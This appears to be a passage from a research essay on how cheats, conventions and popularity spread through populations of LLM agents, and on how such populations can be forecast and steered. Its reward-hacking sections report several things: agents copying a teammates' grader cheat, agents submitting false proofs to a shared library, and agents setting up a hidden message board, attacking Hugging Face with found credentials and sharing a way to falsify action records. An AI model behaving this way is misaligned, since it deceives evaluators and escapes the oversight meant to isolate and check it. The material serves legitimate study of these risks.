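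*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) tested two cheats more systematically. The researchers trained four small open models on programming tasks with a flawed automatic grader. All four learned to cheat, but the methods they used most often differed. The researchers then showed other models code from two of the four, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma 3 12B, as examples of a teammate's work. The table shows how often some of those models used a cheat in their own code after seeing ten examples.

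| Model that saw the examples | After Qwen's examples | After Gemma's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77% | 19% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0% |

Hu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how the cheats looked. Qwen's resembled ordinary code that a programmer might reuse, while Gemma's looked unrelated to the task. But the two sets of examples came from different models, so they may have differed in other ways too. The results also rule out a simple ranking of developers, because here a Claude model copied readily and an OpenAI model hardly at all, the reverse of what Vaid found with newer models.

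Genuine solutions could displace cheats, but often did not on harder tasks. Hu and colleagues set up chains in which each agent saw only the previous agent's passing code, so the original cheater played no part after the first step. On the full set of tasks, genuine solutions generally made up a growing share as the chain went on. On tasks that a model could solve no more than half the time, cheats often persisted. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma's cheat even became more common along the chain, as the code gained more persuasive justifications for it.

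Difficulty matters because cheats spread more easily when agents can solve fewer tasks honestly. Suppose a small share x of the passing code contains a cheat. An agent that looks at k examples has a chance of about kx of seeing one. If it then copies the cheat with probability θ, and agents who see no cheat write honest passing code with probability u, the cheat's share of the next batch is about kθx/u. The share grows only if kθ/u is greater than one. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, a cheat dies out if agents can solve 80% of the tasks honestly (kθ/u = 0.63), but spreads if they can solve only 30% (1.67). The merit view therefore does better on easy work, where there are plenty of correct solutions to copy.

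Each chain began with only one of the two cheats. To find out whether a cheat with a head start can beat a more appealing one, researchers would have to put both into the same populations and vary which came first.

### A shared library and a hidden message board

Sometimes agents discover the first cheat themselves. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case study in which 100 agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. They genuinely solved 37 in the first hour. Then one agent found a way to get false proofs accepted. The system added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the false ones and learned the method. Within 27 minutes, agents had claimed all 34 remaining problems.

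About 14% of agents cheated, 9% willingly and 5% after first refusing. One of the latter had watched others cheat without consequences and concluded that the threatened punishment was a bluff. Another 24% objected, for example by auditing the library, warning their peers or calling for a boycott, and 62% never noticed the cheating. Yet false proofs made up nearly half of the final total, because each problem closed as soon as someone submitted an accepted proof, which let a small minority produce a large share of the group's output.

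The researchers also saw cheating in other independent runs, so it did not depend on a single lucky discovery. The shared model, the flawed grader and the race to finish first are more likely explanations. Luck may still have determined which agent discovered the cheat and how soon, and comparing the runs on those points would help measure how much luck mattered.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face only once. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the agents' hidden message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another. One agent with an impossible task started the board on 8 July to ask for help. More than 50 others joined within a few hours, and about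 1,200 had taken part by 13 July.

At first, the agents pursued several plans for getting credit on impossible tasks. On 11 July, one agent made a breakthrough against Hugging Face, and a second agent reproduced it and posted the result. Hundreds of agents then stopped what they were doing and joined the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period quickly took part.

This looks like an information cascade, but the reproduced result was real evidence that the plan was making progress. The agents were also similar before they met. About 95% of them ran on the same internal model, and those that found the board had usually been looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had also trained its agents to work together in some cases. Posting a technique on the board was not enough to make agents adopt it. A technique for falsifying records of their actions appeared on the same board,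 and only about 7% used it.

Some kind of message board would probably have appeared whichever agent founded it. Agents had been using similar boards in training since May. According to Anderson, OpenAI cleared an earlier board without noticing it, and the agents later set one up again.

The choice of target was not just luck either, because agents were already searching for Hugging Face credentials, hoping to learn how their work was scored, when one found a working set on the internet. Luck may have mattered more in whether and when that search succeeded, and in which agents became leaders. One leading coordinator happened to have the same task as the founder, which gave it a file of research in progress. While active, it sent about 10% of assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. In a rerun, another agent might have filled that role,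 or the group might have stayed with one of its earlier plans, but with only one history, nobody can say how likely either was. Many of the figures are estimates, because Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents to read most of the material and found errors in the agents' work.

### Which agents get the attention

Cumulative advantage can also apply to the agents themselves. In a network with preferential attachment, those with the most connections tend to attract the most new ones. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) let networks of up to 100 agents form as the agents answered questions or debated. Each network started with four unconnected agents, two of one type and two of another, such as a stronger and a weaker model.

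The agents decided how much to communicate with each contact, but a program chose whom they met. It picked an agent of a given type with probability

(C + δN) / (C_total + δN_total)

where C is the amount of communication that type has received so far, N is its number of agents, and δ is a constant that gives everyone some chance of being picked. A similar rule determined who sent the messages. The program therefore guaranteed some advantage to types that were already prominent, whatever the agents thought of them.

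Stronger models often became central, as the merit view would predict. With some role instructions, weaker models became central instead, which Zhang and Krishnamurthy call a glass-ceiling effect. In both cases, the advantage came from a type's model or instructions, not from early luck.

However, the study could hardly have detected lasting effects of luck. Its theory assumes that the network has only one stable equilibrium. The researchers tested the theory by averaging 50 independent simulations, which helps reveal a systematic advantage but hides differences between runs. They also measured the prominence of types rather than of individual agents, so chance could still decide which agent of the favoured type becomes the hub.

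If a few agents receive most of the attention, their mistakes affect the group's estimate more. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, measure how concentrated this influence is with the effective sample size, 1/Σqᵢ², where qᵢ is the weight of agent i's initial information in the group's final estimate. If 100 agents have equal weight, the effective sample size is 100. If one agent has half the weight and the other 99 share the rest equally, it is about four. They prove that when agents attend very narrowly to the most influential sources, the effective sample size can stay below eight no matter how many agents there are. In such a group, adding agents would not average out the bad luck of a few prominent ones.

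Attention on Moltbook was extremely concentrated. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) studied the site's first 12 days and found a Gini coefficient of 0.992 for upvotes received per account, compared with 0.601 for posts written per account. The top 1% of accounts received 97% of the upvotes. The earliest quarter of accounts to post averaged 1,692 upvotes each, and the latest quarter averaged 1.9. A few very large successes inflate the first average, but the medians also differed, at 21 and 1.

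Cumulative advantage would produce this pattern, but Price and colleagues list other explanations. The early accounts had more time to collect votes and faced less competition. Their operators may have been more skilled, or the site may have promoted them. The degree of inequality also depends on what is measured. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) reports a Gini coefficient of only 0.68 for upvotes across 28,683 individual posts, and *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) finds that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions.

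The cause of the concentration is unclear. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* suggests that Moltbook's "hot page" created a feedback loop by displaying posts that were already popular. But *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found that 85.9% of first contacts between agents came through new posts rather than trending content, mentions or direct messages. This weakens the hot-page explanation, though agents could have found each other through new posts and still voted for trending ones. Feng and colleagues found another possible loop, in which agents posted more after receiving many upvotes. Content probably mattered too, since posts over 2,000 characters averaged 15.8 upvotes and those under 500 averaged 3.0. Moltbook launched only once, so it is unknown whether the same accounts would rise to the top again.

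### First offers, products and software

Agents that shop for people can favor whoever arrives first, even if they never see another agent's choices. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which assistant agents ordered from restaurants and hired contractors. They accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely accepted the third.

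The researchers ran each experiment five times. The advantage of replying first does not accumulate, because each customer starts afresh and winning one sale by luck does not make the next more likely. If equally good businesses were also equally fast on average, their sales would even out over many customers. A business that always replied first would win most sales, but because of its speed, not luck.

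Training may reduce the habit. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an untrained selling agent pursued the buyer who opened with $10.50, slightly more than the others, and never approached one who could have paid $40.11. An agent trained on such negotiations started by trying all three buyers. A single transcript is only weak evidence of how common the problem is.

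The order of a list can also affect which option agents choose. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), agents chose between software tools with identical descriptions, and the first tool's share was about 72 percentage points higher than the second's, although Claude preferred the second. But in Magentic Marketplace, the strongest models chose about equally often from every position. If a directory listed the most used tools first, agents that strongly prefer the top position could give a tool that was lucky early on a lasting lead.

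Claims of popularity influence some models much more than others. Magentic Marketplace gave some businesses invented reviews and customer numbers. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, but some smaller models sent those businesses more money. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) expressed the effect on GPT-4o as a price premium. For headphones, the premium was 0.7% for a weak claim of popularity, 1.3% for a moderate one, 12.9% for a strong one and 21.4% for a very strong one. This resembles an influence curve with a sudden jump, but the stronger claims also used more forceful language, so the customer numbers may not have caused the jump.

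For many products, the model may matter more than any of these cues. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) randomised prices, positions and other features in a mock online shop, and found that the same products had very different market shares depending on whether the shopper was Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each choice was separate, with no history of earlier choices, so the results are evidence of model bias but don't show how early sales would affect later ones.

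Past choices of software libraries, the packages of ready-made code that programmers build on, could shape what agents choose now, but people made many of those past choices. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that coding agents mostly use the standard libraries for each programming language. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) warns that models may overlook newer and better alternatives, and that their code could reinforce the dominance of whatever was common in their training data. A library that became popular among people by luck could then keep its lead because models are biased toward it. Neither study tested whether other libraries could have become standard, so the current ones may be popular because they are good.

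*Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026) applies a design like Music Lab's to a work task. Agents in separate communities decide which research papers to read in full, with or without seeing counts of earlier choices. A similar experiment on software libraries could separate a model's existing preferences from early luck, but measuring merit would also require independently testing how well each library works.

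## How far can the winner be predicted?

Someone about to launch a population of agents might want to forecast which option will win, how likely each outcome is, whether lock-in is possible, and, once the run has started, how it will end. Path dependence rules out only the first, a confident forecast of the winner before the run starts.

In the Amber and Blue example, suppose that agents pick Amber 60% of the time when earlier choices are evenly split, that social influence has strength b = 4, and that agents arrive one after another, starting with no earlier choices to look at. The table gives the best available forecasts.

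| Question | Best available forecast |
|---|---|
| Which option will win? | Amber, but this will be wrong nearly four times in ten |
| What are the odds? | About 60% for Amber and 40% for Blue |
| Is lock-in possible? | Yes, Blue can hold a lasting majority of about 96% |
| How will a run end once the first agent has chosen? | The first agent's choice will win more than 95% of the time |

Better knowledge of the agents would not improve the forecast in the top row, because the outcome depends on a choice that nobody has made yet. Where only one outcome is possible, or the starting conditions strongly favour one, the winner is predictable, as it was in Flint and colleagues' large naming-game populations.

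### Asking one agent the same question 200 times

All of these forecasts require knowing how agents respond to what others have chosen. This is hard to measure in people, because they remember their earlier answers and nobody would answer thousands of versions of the same question. An LLM agent with no memory can answer one prompt 200 times, and each answer is an independent draw from the same probabilities. Researchers can then change one detail, such as how many contacts have shared a post, and ask another 200 times. With 200 answers, the standard error of a measured probability is at most 3.5 percentage points.

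Another advantage, which Baumann and Starnini (2026) point out in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, is that an agent given the same prompt behaves the same way in a test as in a population, whereas people may act differently in a laboratory. De Marzo and colleagues had already used measured responses to predict which majorities could last, but all their agents saw the whole group. Baumann and Starnini studied networks in which some agents have many more contacts than others.

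### Predicting how far a post will spread

The agents ran on a small open model from Mistral and decided whether to share one of four political posts. Each prompt described a social media user who tries to maximise engagement. It included the text of the post and the number of followed accounts that supported it, such as 2 out of 10. The agent had to answer yes or no.

Baumann and Starnini built three networks, each with 1,000 agents. Two had random links, with an average of two contacts per agent in one and five in the other. In the third, most agents had three to five contacts, but a few hubs had many more, up to 155. A randomly chosen fraction of agents posted first. The others decided whether to share the post each time another of their contacts shared it, so an agent that declined could get another chance later. For every post and network, they ran 100 cascades at each of up to 12 starting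 fractions.

They also measured how single agents respond to the same prompts. For each of 147 different numbers of contacts, they tested every possible number of sharers among those contacts, with 200 queries per combination. This took about two million queries per post.

Agents that saw 2 of their 10 contacts share a post almost never shared it themselves (probability at most 0.01). Agents that saw 20 of 100 share it did so with a probability of 0.20 to 0.94, depending on the post. An influence curve based on popularity alone would give the same probability in both cases, because 20% of contacts had shared the post in each. Agents with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once 28% to 34% of them had, while agents with 152 contacts needed only 8% to 12%.

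The content of the post mattered most to agents with few contacts. The table shows how often an agent shared each post after one of its three contacts had. It also shows the predicted tipping point, the initial fraction of agents needed for the post to reach half the network.

| Post | Shares after 1 of 3 contacts | Tipping point, two contacts on average | Tipping point, five contacts on average | Tipping point, network with hubs |
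|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migration must be limited | 20% | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Migration must be stopped | 2% | above 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| The police should be defunded | 23% | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Everybody should have the right to own a gun | 82% | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

Baumann and Starnini first worked out how likely an agent is to have shared after several chances, to get from single answers to these predictions. Suppose an agent shares with probability 10% when one contact has shared, 20% when two have and 40% when three have. The chance that it declines all three times is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 43%, so the chance that it has shared by then is 57%.

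The next step is to find a level of sharing that sustains itself. In simplified notation, the condition is

q = s + (1 − s)A(q)

Here s is the starting share, and q is the probability that an agent at the end of a randomly chosen link has shared the post by the time the cascade stops. A(q) is the average probability that such an agent shares if it was not one of the starters and each of its other contacts has shared with probability q. The cascade stops at the lowest value of q that solves the equation. On the denser networks, that solution disappears when s passes a critical value, and the cascade jumps to a much higher solution. On the sparsest network, most posts spread gradually further as s increased, with no jump.

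The predicted tipping points were close to those observed in the live populations. With five contacts on average, the observed tipping points ranged from 5.9% to 20.6% across the four posts, compared with a predicted range of 5.8% to 21.1%. On the network with hubs, they ranged from 5.6% to 14.7%, compared with a predicted 4.4% to 13.3%.

### Why one curve for all agents fails

Baumann and Starnini also tried predicting the cascades from a single curve, the average of the measured responses over every number of contacts found in the network. On the network with hubs, this curve implied that every post would take off from a starting share of 1% or less.

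The average gave each number of contacts equal weight, regardless of how many agents had that number. Numbers of ten or more therefore made up 94% of the average, although only 11% of agents had that many contacts. Well-connected agents share once a smaller fraction of their contacts have shared, so the curve made typical agents seem far too willing to share.

For the gun post on the sparsest network, the error went the other way. The average curve gave an agent a 45% chance of sharing after one of its three contacts had shared, but the measured rate was 82%, so the curve failed to predict a cascade that reached most of the network. Because the direction of the error depends on the post, no single correction for the shape of the network can fix it. Weighting the average by how many agents had each number of contacts reduced the typical error in a cascade's final size from 14% of the network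 to 9%.

The error disappears when all agents have the same number of contacts. A single curve can therefore work well when every agent sees every other agent, but fail when the same agents are placed in a network where some have more contacts than others.

### What the forecast leaves out

The full measurement was almost bound to work in this experiment. The agents had no memory and knew only the post, their number of contacts and how many of those contacts had shared it, so the measurement covered everything that could affect a decision. Agents in real use may also remember past exchanges, read arguments and know who is making them. Each of these adds to what a forecaster has to measure, and the measurement already takes many queries, since their number grows with the square of the largest number of contacts.

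The study used one model, one prompt and artificial networks in which an agent's contacts rarely knew one another. The forecast also depends on the agents staying the same, so an update to the model would require new measurements. Even under these conditions, the police post spread slightly earlier than the full measurement predicted. On both random networks, its live results were closer to the forecast from the average curve than to the one from the full measurement.

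Each cascade also involved only one post, so the experiment did not test which of several competing posts would win. Close to a tipping point, the post spread through the network in some runs and died out in others with the same starting share, so even a perfect measurement would give only the probability that it spreads.

### Checking forecasts against whole groups

A model can predict individual agents well and still be wrong about the group. When it simulates several rounds, it bases later predictions on its earlier ones, so small errors can build up. Itkin (2026) tested this in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, using 9,455 of the group discussions that El and colleagues had recorded, as well as new ones. Information about neighbours' opinions improved predictions of individual agents in all 16 comparisons on the recorded data. It improved forecasts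 of the group's average opinion only in some tests, depending on whether they involved new networks as well as new questions.

El and colleagues found a similar gap in a group of 64 agents, half running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their fitted rule predicted agents' next opinions with about 81% accuracy, on a measure that corrects for how rarely agents change their minds. Accuracy fell to about 69% when they used the rule to simulate every round from the initial opinions.

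They also ran each of their main groups four times with the same personas, question and network. The four runs often ended differently, with one keeping its initial majority, for example, while another lost it. When they did, no forecast based only on the set-up could have been right about all four.

The odds were much easier to predict. El and colleagues sorted the outcomes into five types, such as keeping a majority or switching to the other side, and compared how common each type was in real and simulated groups. The average difference was about three percentage points for mathematics problems and five for political statements, and the largest was about ten. The simulated agents switched back and forth too often, but these errors mostly cancelled out at the group level.

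### Forecasting from the first ten choices

The Pólya urn shows how quickly early choices can improve a forecast. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, neither colour is favoured before the first draw. If the first ten draws split seven to three, the urn then holds eight balls of the leading colour and four of the other. The leader now has about an 89% chance (1,816/2,048) of ending with the majority, which equals the chance of getting no more than seven heads in 11 tosses of a fair coin.

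The leader's final share is much less certain. It has a 90% chance of falling between 44% and 87%, so the leader could still finish narrowly behind or far ahead.

A seven-to-three split is only one possible start. The next table shows how often a forecaster would correctly predict the winner by always picking the current leader and tossing a coin when there is a tie, averaged over all possible starts.

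| Draws observed | Forecasts that are right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 100 | 96% |

Each further improvement takes many more draws, because the runs that remain uncertain are the close ones.

The same early lead can predict different outcomes, depending on how strongly earlier choices influence later agents. Suppose Blue leads Amber by seven to three in the Amber and Blue example. If the strength of influence is b = 2, the next agent picks Blue only 60% of the time, so Blue's lead tends to shrink. If b = 4, that figure is 77%, and Blue will probably win. Early choices are therefore most useful to a forecaster who has already measured how agents respond to them.

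Early choices can be very informative about the winner when agents copy strongly, as the first 30 agents' choices were in Hashemi and colleagues' song experiment. Itkin's results are more mixed. After three observed rounds, information about past opinions improved forecasts for groups running on a Qwen model, but a simple two-state model fitted to those rounds did better than a detailed network model adjusted to the same rounds.

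### The limits found for human cascades

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, call forecasting from early results "peeking". A film's opening weekend predicts its total earnings well, for instance, but knowing this does not help anyone make a hit. To test how well success can be predicted beforehand, they tried to forecast how many times people would retweet a link on Twitter using only information available when it was posted.

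The study used 852 million tweets from February 2015. Its models predicted retweets from the content of the link, the author's followers and topics, and how well the author's earlier tweets and the same link had done before. It measured accuracy with R², the fraction of the variation in retweets that a forecast explains. R² is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that always guesses the average.

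The best model reached an R² of 0.42 on all the tweets and 0.48 on those with complete information. A tweet's content alone predicted very little, with an R² below 0.05. The past success of the tweet's author alone predicted nearly as well as all the information combined.

More than half of the variation therefore remained unexplained, either because the model lacked information or because of luck. To separate the two, Martin and colleagues simulated cascades in a network of seven million users. They knew exactly how contagious each item was and who had posted it first, and they ran each combination of item and first poster 1,000 times.

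When all items were equally contagious, perfect knowledge gave an R² of about 0.93. When contagiousness varied by 15% between items, R² fell to 0.60, probably because the more contagious items produced larger and more variable cascades. Imperfect knowledge also lowered R². In a simulation with equally contagious items, it fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the typical error in estimating contagiousness rose from 20% to 30% of the true value.

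With LLM agents, researchers can reduce estimation errors by querying the model until they know its responses precisely, but this does not remove the luck that remained in the simulations with perfect knowledge. The figures from those simulations should not be applied to AI populations, because they describe the size of cascades in one simple model of contagion, and a few huge cascades can strongly affect R². A large population of agents with only one stable equilibrium could be far more predictable than Twitter.

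### A practical sequence

A forecaster should start by measuring agents' responses in the setting where they will work. The test prompts should have the same wording, memory, number of contacts and display of earlier choices as the real ones. If some agents have many more contacts than others, the forecaster should measure each group separately.

The next step is to use these responses to find the equilibria. If there is only one, the long-run winner is known, and we only need to predict how long the population will take to get there. If there are several, lock-in may be possible, and the odds depend on how the population starts.

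Replicas of the whole population can then estimate those odds, provided they start the same way the real one will. They also test whether the measurements missed something. Thirty replicas give only a rough estimate. If Amber's true chance of winning is 60%, its share of wins will typically fall between about 43% and 77%, and an outcome that never occurs in 30 replicas could still have a probability of nearly 10%. With 100 replicas, the margin of error for Amber's share shrinks from about 17 percentage points to 10.

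Once the real population is running, the forecaster should update the odds as the first choices come in. With AI agents, the forecaster may also be able to copy the population's current state, including the agents' memories and the displayed counts, and run new replicas from there. If nearly all the replicas end with the same winner, the result is probably settled. If they split, the population may be close to an unstable equilibrium, where a few more choices could still change the result.

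## How a population can be steered, and whether the change lasts

An operator can influence which option wins by changing what agents see, by giving one option a head start, or by adding agents that never change their choice. Early interventions usually take less effort than late ones. Whether the effect outlasts the intervention depends mainly on how many stable outcomes the population has.

### Collecting judgements before agents can copy

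A simple precaution is to have some agents choose without seeing each other's choices, and to display counts only afterwards. The counts then start with many independent choices, so they will probably be close to what the agents prefer on their own.

The table shows how much this helps in the Amber and Blue example, giving the approximate chance that Blue takes over. Agents again pick Amber 60% of the time when the two are evenly split, and social influence has strength b = 4.

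| Agents who choose before the counts appear | Chance that Blue takes over |
|---|---|
| 0 | nearly 40% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 30 | 3% |
| 100 | less than 0.1% |

This is easy with LLM agents, since a hundred of them can choose at the same time. It protects against luck, but not against a bias that all the agents share.

Hussain and Nielbo recommend that agents that can work out an answer themselves do so before seeing their peers' answers. They did not test that order, since their prompts already contained the peers' answers when the model began to reason. Even so, reasoning helped in subjects such as mathematics and physics. With reasoning, models kept 77.9% of their correct answers when peers were unanimously wrong, up from 70.7% without it, and accepted 72.5% of corrections when peers were unanimously right, up from 62.9%. Reasoning made no clear difference in subjects that mostly require recall,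 even though models had the same space to reason. The benefit therefore seems to come from evidence that does not depend on the group.

### Hiding counts, shuffling lists and reading more

Hiding the counts altogether removes this kind of copying. In Hashemi and colleagues' song experiment, groups of agents that saw no counts produced almost identical results. But hiding the counts also removes information that can help an agent with limited time find good options.

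Listing options in random order is a milder measure, because it leaves the counts visible but stops popular options from also getting the best positions. In 12 of the 13 models, agents' choices diverged less from independent appeal when options were listed in random order than when they were ranked by popularity, but with random order they still diverged significantly in all 13.

Agents can also inspect more options before choosing. An agent that reads four of 48 songs has to rule out the other 44 by their titles and counts. Hashemi and colleagues repeated the popularity-ranked version of their experiment with agents that read twelve songs each. The average divergence from independent appeal fell from 1.19 to 0.75, and it fell in every model. Unpredictability fell in 11 of the 13 models, but only from 2.4 to 2.0 percentage points on average.

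Relative to chance, the worlds became less predictable when agents read twelve songs instead of four. Groups choosing without counts also differed less from one another, with the average gap falling from 0.28 to 0.16 points, roughly the drop expected from collecting three times as many recommendations. Worlds with counts differed from one another 8.6 times as much as these groups did when agents read four songs, and 13 times as much when they read twelve. Reading twelve songs tripled the amount of lyrics each agent had to read and brought the final shares closer to what agents preferred on their own, but early luck still mattered a great deal.

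### Ranking by estimated quality

A site can keep both the counts and a ranked list, but rank by something other than popularity. *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2017) estimated a story's quality by dividing its recommendations by the number of times people had opened it. Suppose 200 people opened a famous story and 80 recommended it, while 20 opened an obscure story and 10 recommended it. The famous story is more popular, but the obscure one has the higher estimated quality, at 50% against 40%. Extra attention does not automatically improve a story's rank under this measure, because it adds readers as well as recommendations.

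The researchers recruited 1,621 people through online advertisements and showed each person ten science stories. Each participant opened one story and decided whether to recommend it. Each of the four designs in the table ran in four parallel worlds of about 100 people. In two designs, bars beside the titles showed how many recommendations each story had received.

| Order of the stories | Bars visible | Top story's average share | Gini coefficient |
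|---|---|---|---|
| Most recommended first | Yes | 50% | 0.57 |
| Highest estimated quality first | Yes | 35% | 0.52 |
| Highest estimated quality first | No | 27% | 0.45 |
| Random | No | 19% | 0.35 |

With the popularity ranking, a different story won in each world, and two of the four winners were of low quality. When the site ranked stories by quality and displayed the bars, the winner was always one of two stories of similar quality, and unpredictability was significantly lower than with the popularity ranking. It was not significantly higher than in the designs without bars, but Abeliuk and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 16 to 50 worlds per design to detect differences as small as those they observed.

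The experiment probably overstates the benefit. The researchers pooled data from all 16 worlds to estimate quality more accurately, so every quality-ranked world showed stories in the same order at any given moment. That alone would make the worlds more alike. A real site has only one history to learn from. If the first few readers happen to dislike a good story, it may drop down the list and get too few new readers to correct the estimate.

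The ranking also left considerable inequality. In the mathematical model in *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, ranking by quality eventually gives the best product a monopoly, which eliminates variety. But hiding the counts can waste useful information. Abeliuk and co-authors had earlier proved, for a similar model, that their profit-maximising way of displaying products and popularity beats, on average, any policy that hides popularity.

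These results concern people and idealised customers. With LLM agents, the share of readers who recommend an item would partly measure the model's own taste. Ranking by quality would be easier to justify for code, where tests can provide a standard independent of the agents' opinions.

### Giving an option a head start

Steering a population takes the fewest planted choices before any agent has chosen. In the Amber and Blue example, planting one choice for Amber at the start raises its chance of winning from about 60% to about 99%, because the next agent sees that all the choices so far are for Amber.

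Suppose Blue has 96% of the first 1,000 choices without any intervention. To give Amber a better than even chance, an operator must then bring Blue's share below about 60%, which takes roughly 600 planted choices for Amber. If Blue still has 96% after 10,000 choices, it takes roughly 6,000. The number rises because each planted choice is a smaller fraction of a longer record.

Hashemi and colleagues' results suggest that an early push would work on real LLM agents, since the first 30 agents' choices strongly predicted later ones. But the researchers did not plant any of those choices or compare early pushes with late ones.

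How planted agents present their choice may also matter. When four peers just stated a wrong answer, Hussain and Nielbo's models gave up 22.8% of their correct answers on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. That share rose to 24.9% when the peers added a one-line reason and fell to 18.6% when they claimed great certainty.

An early push has two drawbacks. If the population has only one stable outcome, the effect of the push will fade, as van de Rijt's false majorities did. The operator must also choose which option to promote when there is the least evidence about which is best. An operator who collects independent judgements first loses little of the advantage of acting early, because the visible record is still short.

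### Overturning an established convention

Once a convention is in place, an operator can add committed agents, which always use an alternative name whatever their partners do. The critical mass is the smallest fraction of committed agents that can overturn the convention. Below this fraction, the other agents mostly keep the old name, and the two names coexist.

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli used the naming game to measure the critical mass, the share of committed agents needed to overturn an established name. They filled every agent's memory with successful matches on one name, then introduced agents committed to the other. The critical mass ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2. Names that populations favoured when starting from scratch were harder to displace.

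The range reflects differences in experimental setup as well as differences between models. The Llama 3 populations had 48 agents that each remembered three encounters, while the others had 24 agents that remembered five. In a population of 48, 2% is a single agent. The threshold also depends on how long the researchers wait, which was 30 rounds for most models. Passaro and colleagues cite a comparable experiment on people in which the critical mass was 25%.

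Passaro and colleagues also used their simulated networks of 10,000 agents each to test where committed agents have the most effect. In the most uneven network, about half the agents had four or five contacts, while the best-connected 2.5% had 36 to 100. The table gives the median critical mass across models and word pairs.

| Position of the committed agents | Most uneven network | More even network |
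|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 3% | 6% |
| Random | 16% | 13% |
| Worst-connected agents | 35% | 15% |

Well-connected agents have more influence because they take part in more interactions. Each interaction in the simulation used one randomly chosen link, so an agent with 50 contacts took part about ten times as often as one with five. In the uneven network, the best-connected 3% of agents, a random 16% and the worst-connected 35% each account for roughly 16% of all places in interactions. The critical mass therefore seems to depend more on how often other agents meet the committed ones than on how many committed agents there are.

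An operator could change a population with far fewer committed agents by placing them at hubs, and so could an attacker. Limiting how many contacts each agent has would reduce this weakness, but it could make some populations easier to change with randomly placed agents. In Phi-4 populations, randomly placed committed agents had to make up 29% of the population to displace the favoured word when everyone could meet, but only 13% when each agent had four partners. With Llama 3.1, the required share rose from 24% to 31%. These figures are medians, and in 27 cases at least 95% of the population had to be committed.

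A convention's stability also depends on the alternative. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured the critical mass for many pairs of conventions and found that a convention may be hard to replace with one alternative but easy to replace with another. Moving a population to a target convention can therefore sometimes take less total commitment through an intermediate convention than directly, though this was true of fewer than one in ten routes through a single intermediate. An operator who tests only direct challenges could still overestimate how secure a convention is. Flint and colleagues add that the same approach could move a population from a harmful convention to a safer one.

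### When the pressure stops

De Marzo and colleagues tested whether a change lasts by adding stubborn agents to groups of 50 regular agents and later removing them. In one experiment, 35 stubborn agents supported "biological sex classification" over "gender self-identification". The regular agents switched to that position and kept it after the stubborn agents were removed. In another, 225 stubborn agents supported non-renewable energy. The regular agents moved towards that position but returned to renewable energy after the removal.

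Physicists call the persistence in the first case hysteresis, meaning that a group's state depends on past as well as present pressure. No agent had to remember the stubborn agents, because the majority they left behind sustained itself, as in the stuck groups described earlier. On energy, the bias was too strong for such a majority to sustain itself.

In the Amber and Blue example, the number of stubborn agents needed to overturn a majority depends on the direction of the change. For 50 agents who keep revising their choices, with β = 2 (corresponding to b = 4), De Marzo and colleagues' equations imply that about 15 stubborn Blue agents are needed to overturn a large Amber majority, but only about six stubborn Amber agents to overturn a large Blue one. Either change can last after the stubborn agents leave. With ten stubborn Blue agents present, the group could have a majority for either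 option, depending on which it had before they arrived.

To test the equations, the researchers gradually changed the stubborn agents from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and back. The groups switched at different points in each direction, close to where the equations predicted. Some of the difference between the two directions may have been delay, because the group had only about 75 single-agent updates at each step, or one and a half per agent. Adding stubborn agents and then removing them tests more directly whether a change lasts.

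In Flint and colleagues' simulations with three conventions, committed agents could often leave before the change was complete because the population was already moving towards the target. But in 3% to 13% of cases, removing them early let a convention that nobody was promoting take over. An operator would need to monitor the population after removing the committed agents and be ready to bring them back.

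If the population has only one stable outcome, an operator who wants a different one must either maintain the pressure indefinitely or change what causes the bias, for example by using another model, rewriting the instructions or changing the rewards. When agents copy a cheat because a faulty test accepts it, repairing the test addresses the cause, but adding honest agents may not.

### The cost of resisting the group

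Copying also spreads correct answers, so making agents more independent can make them less accurate. Hussain and Nielbo measured both effects with two quantities: resistance, the share of correct answers a model keeps when its peers are unanimously wrong, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers it corrects when its peers are unanimously right.

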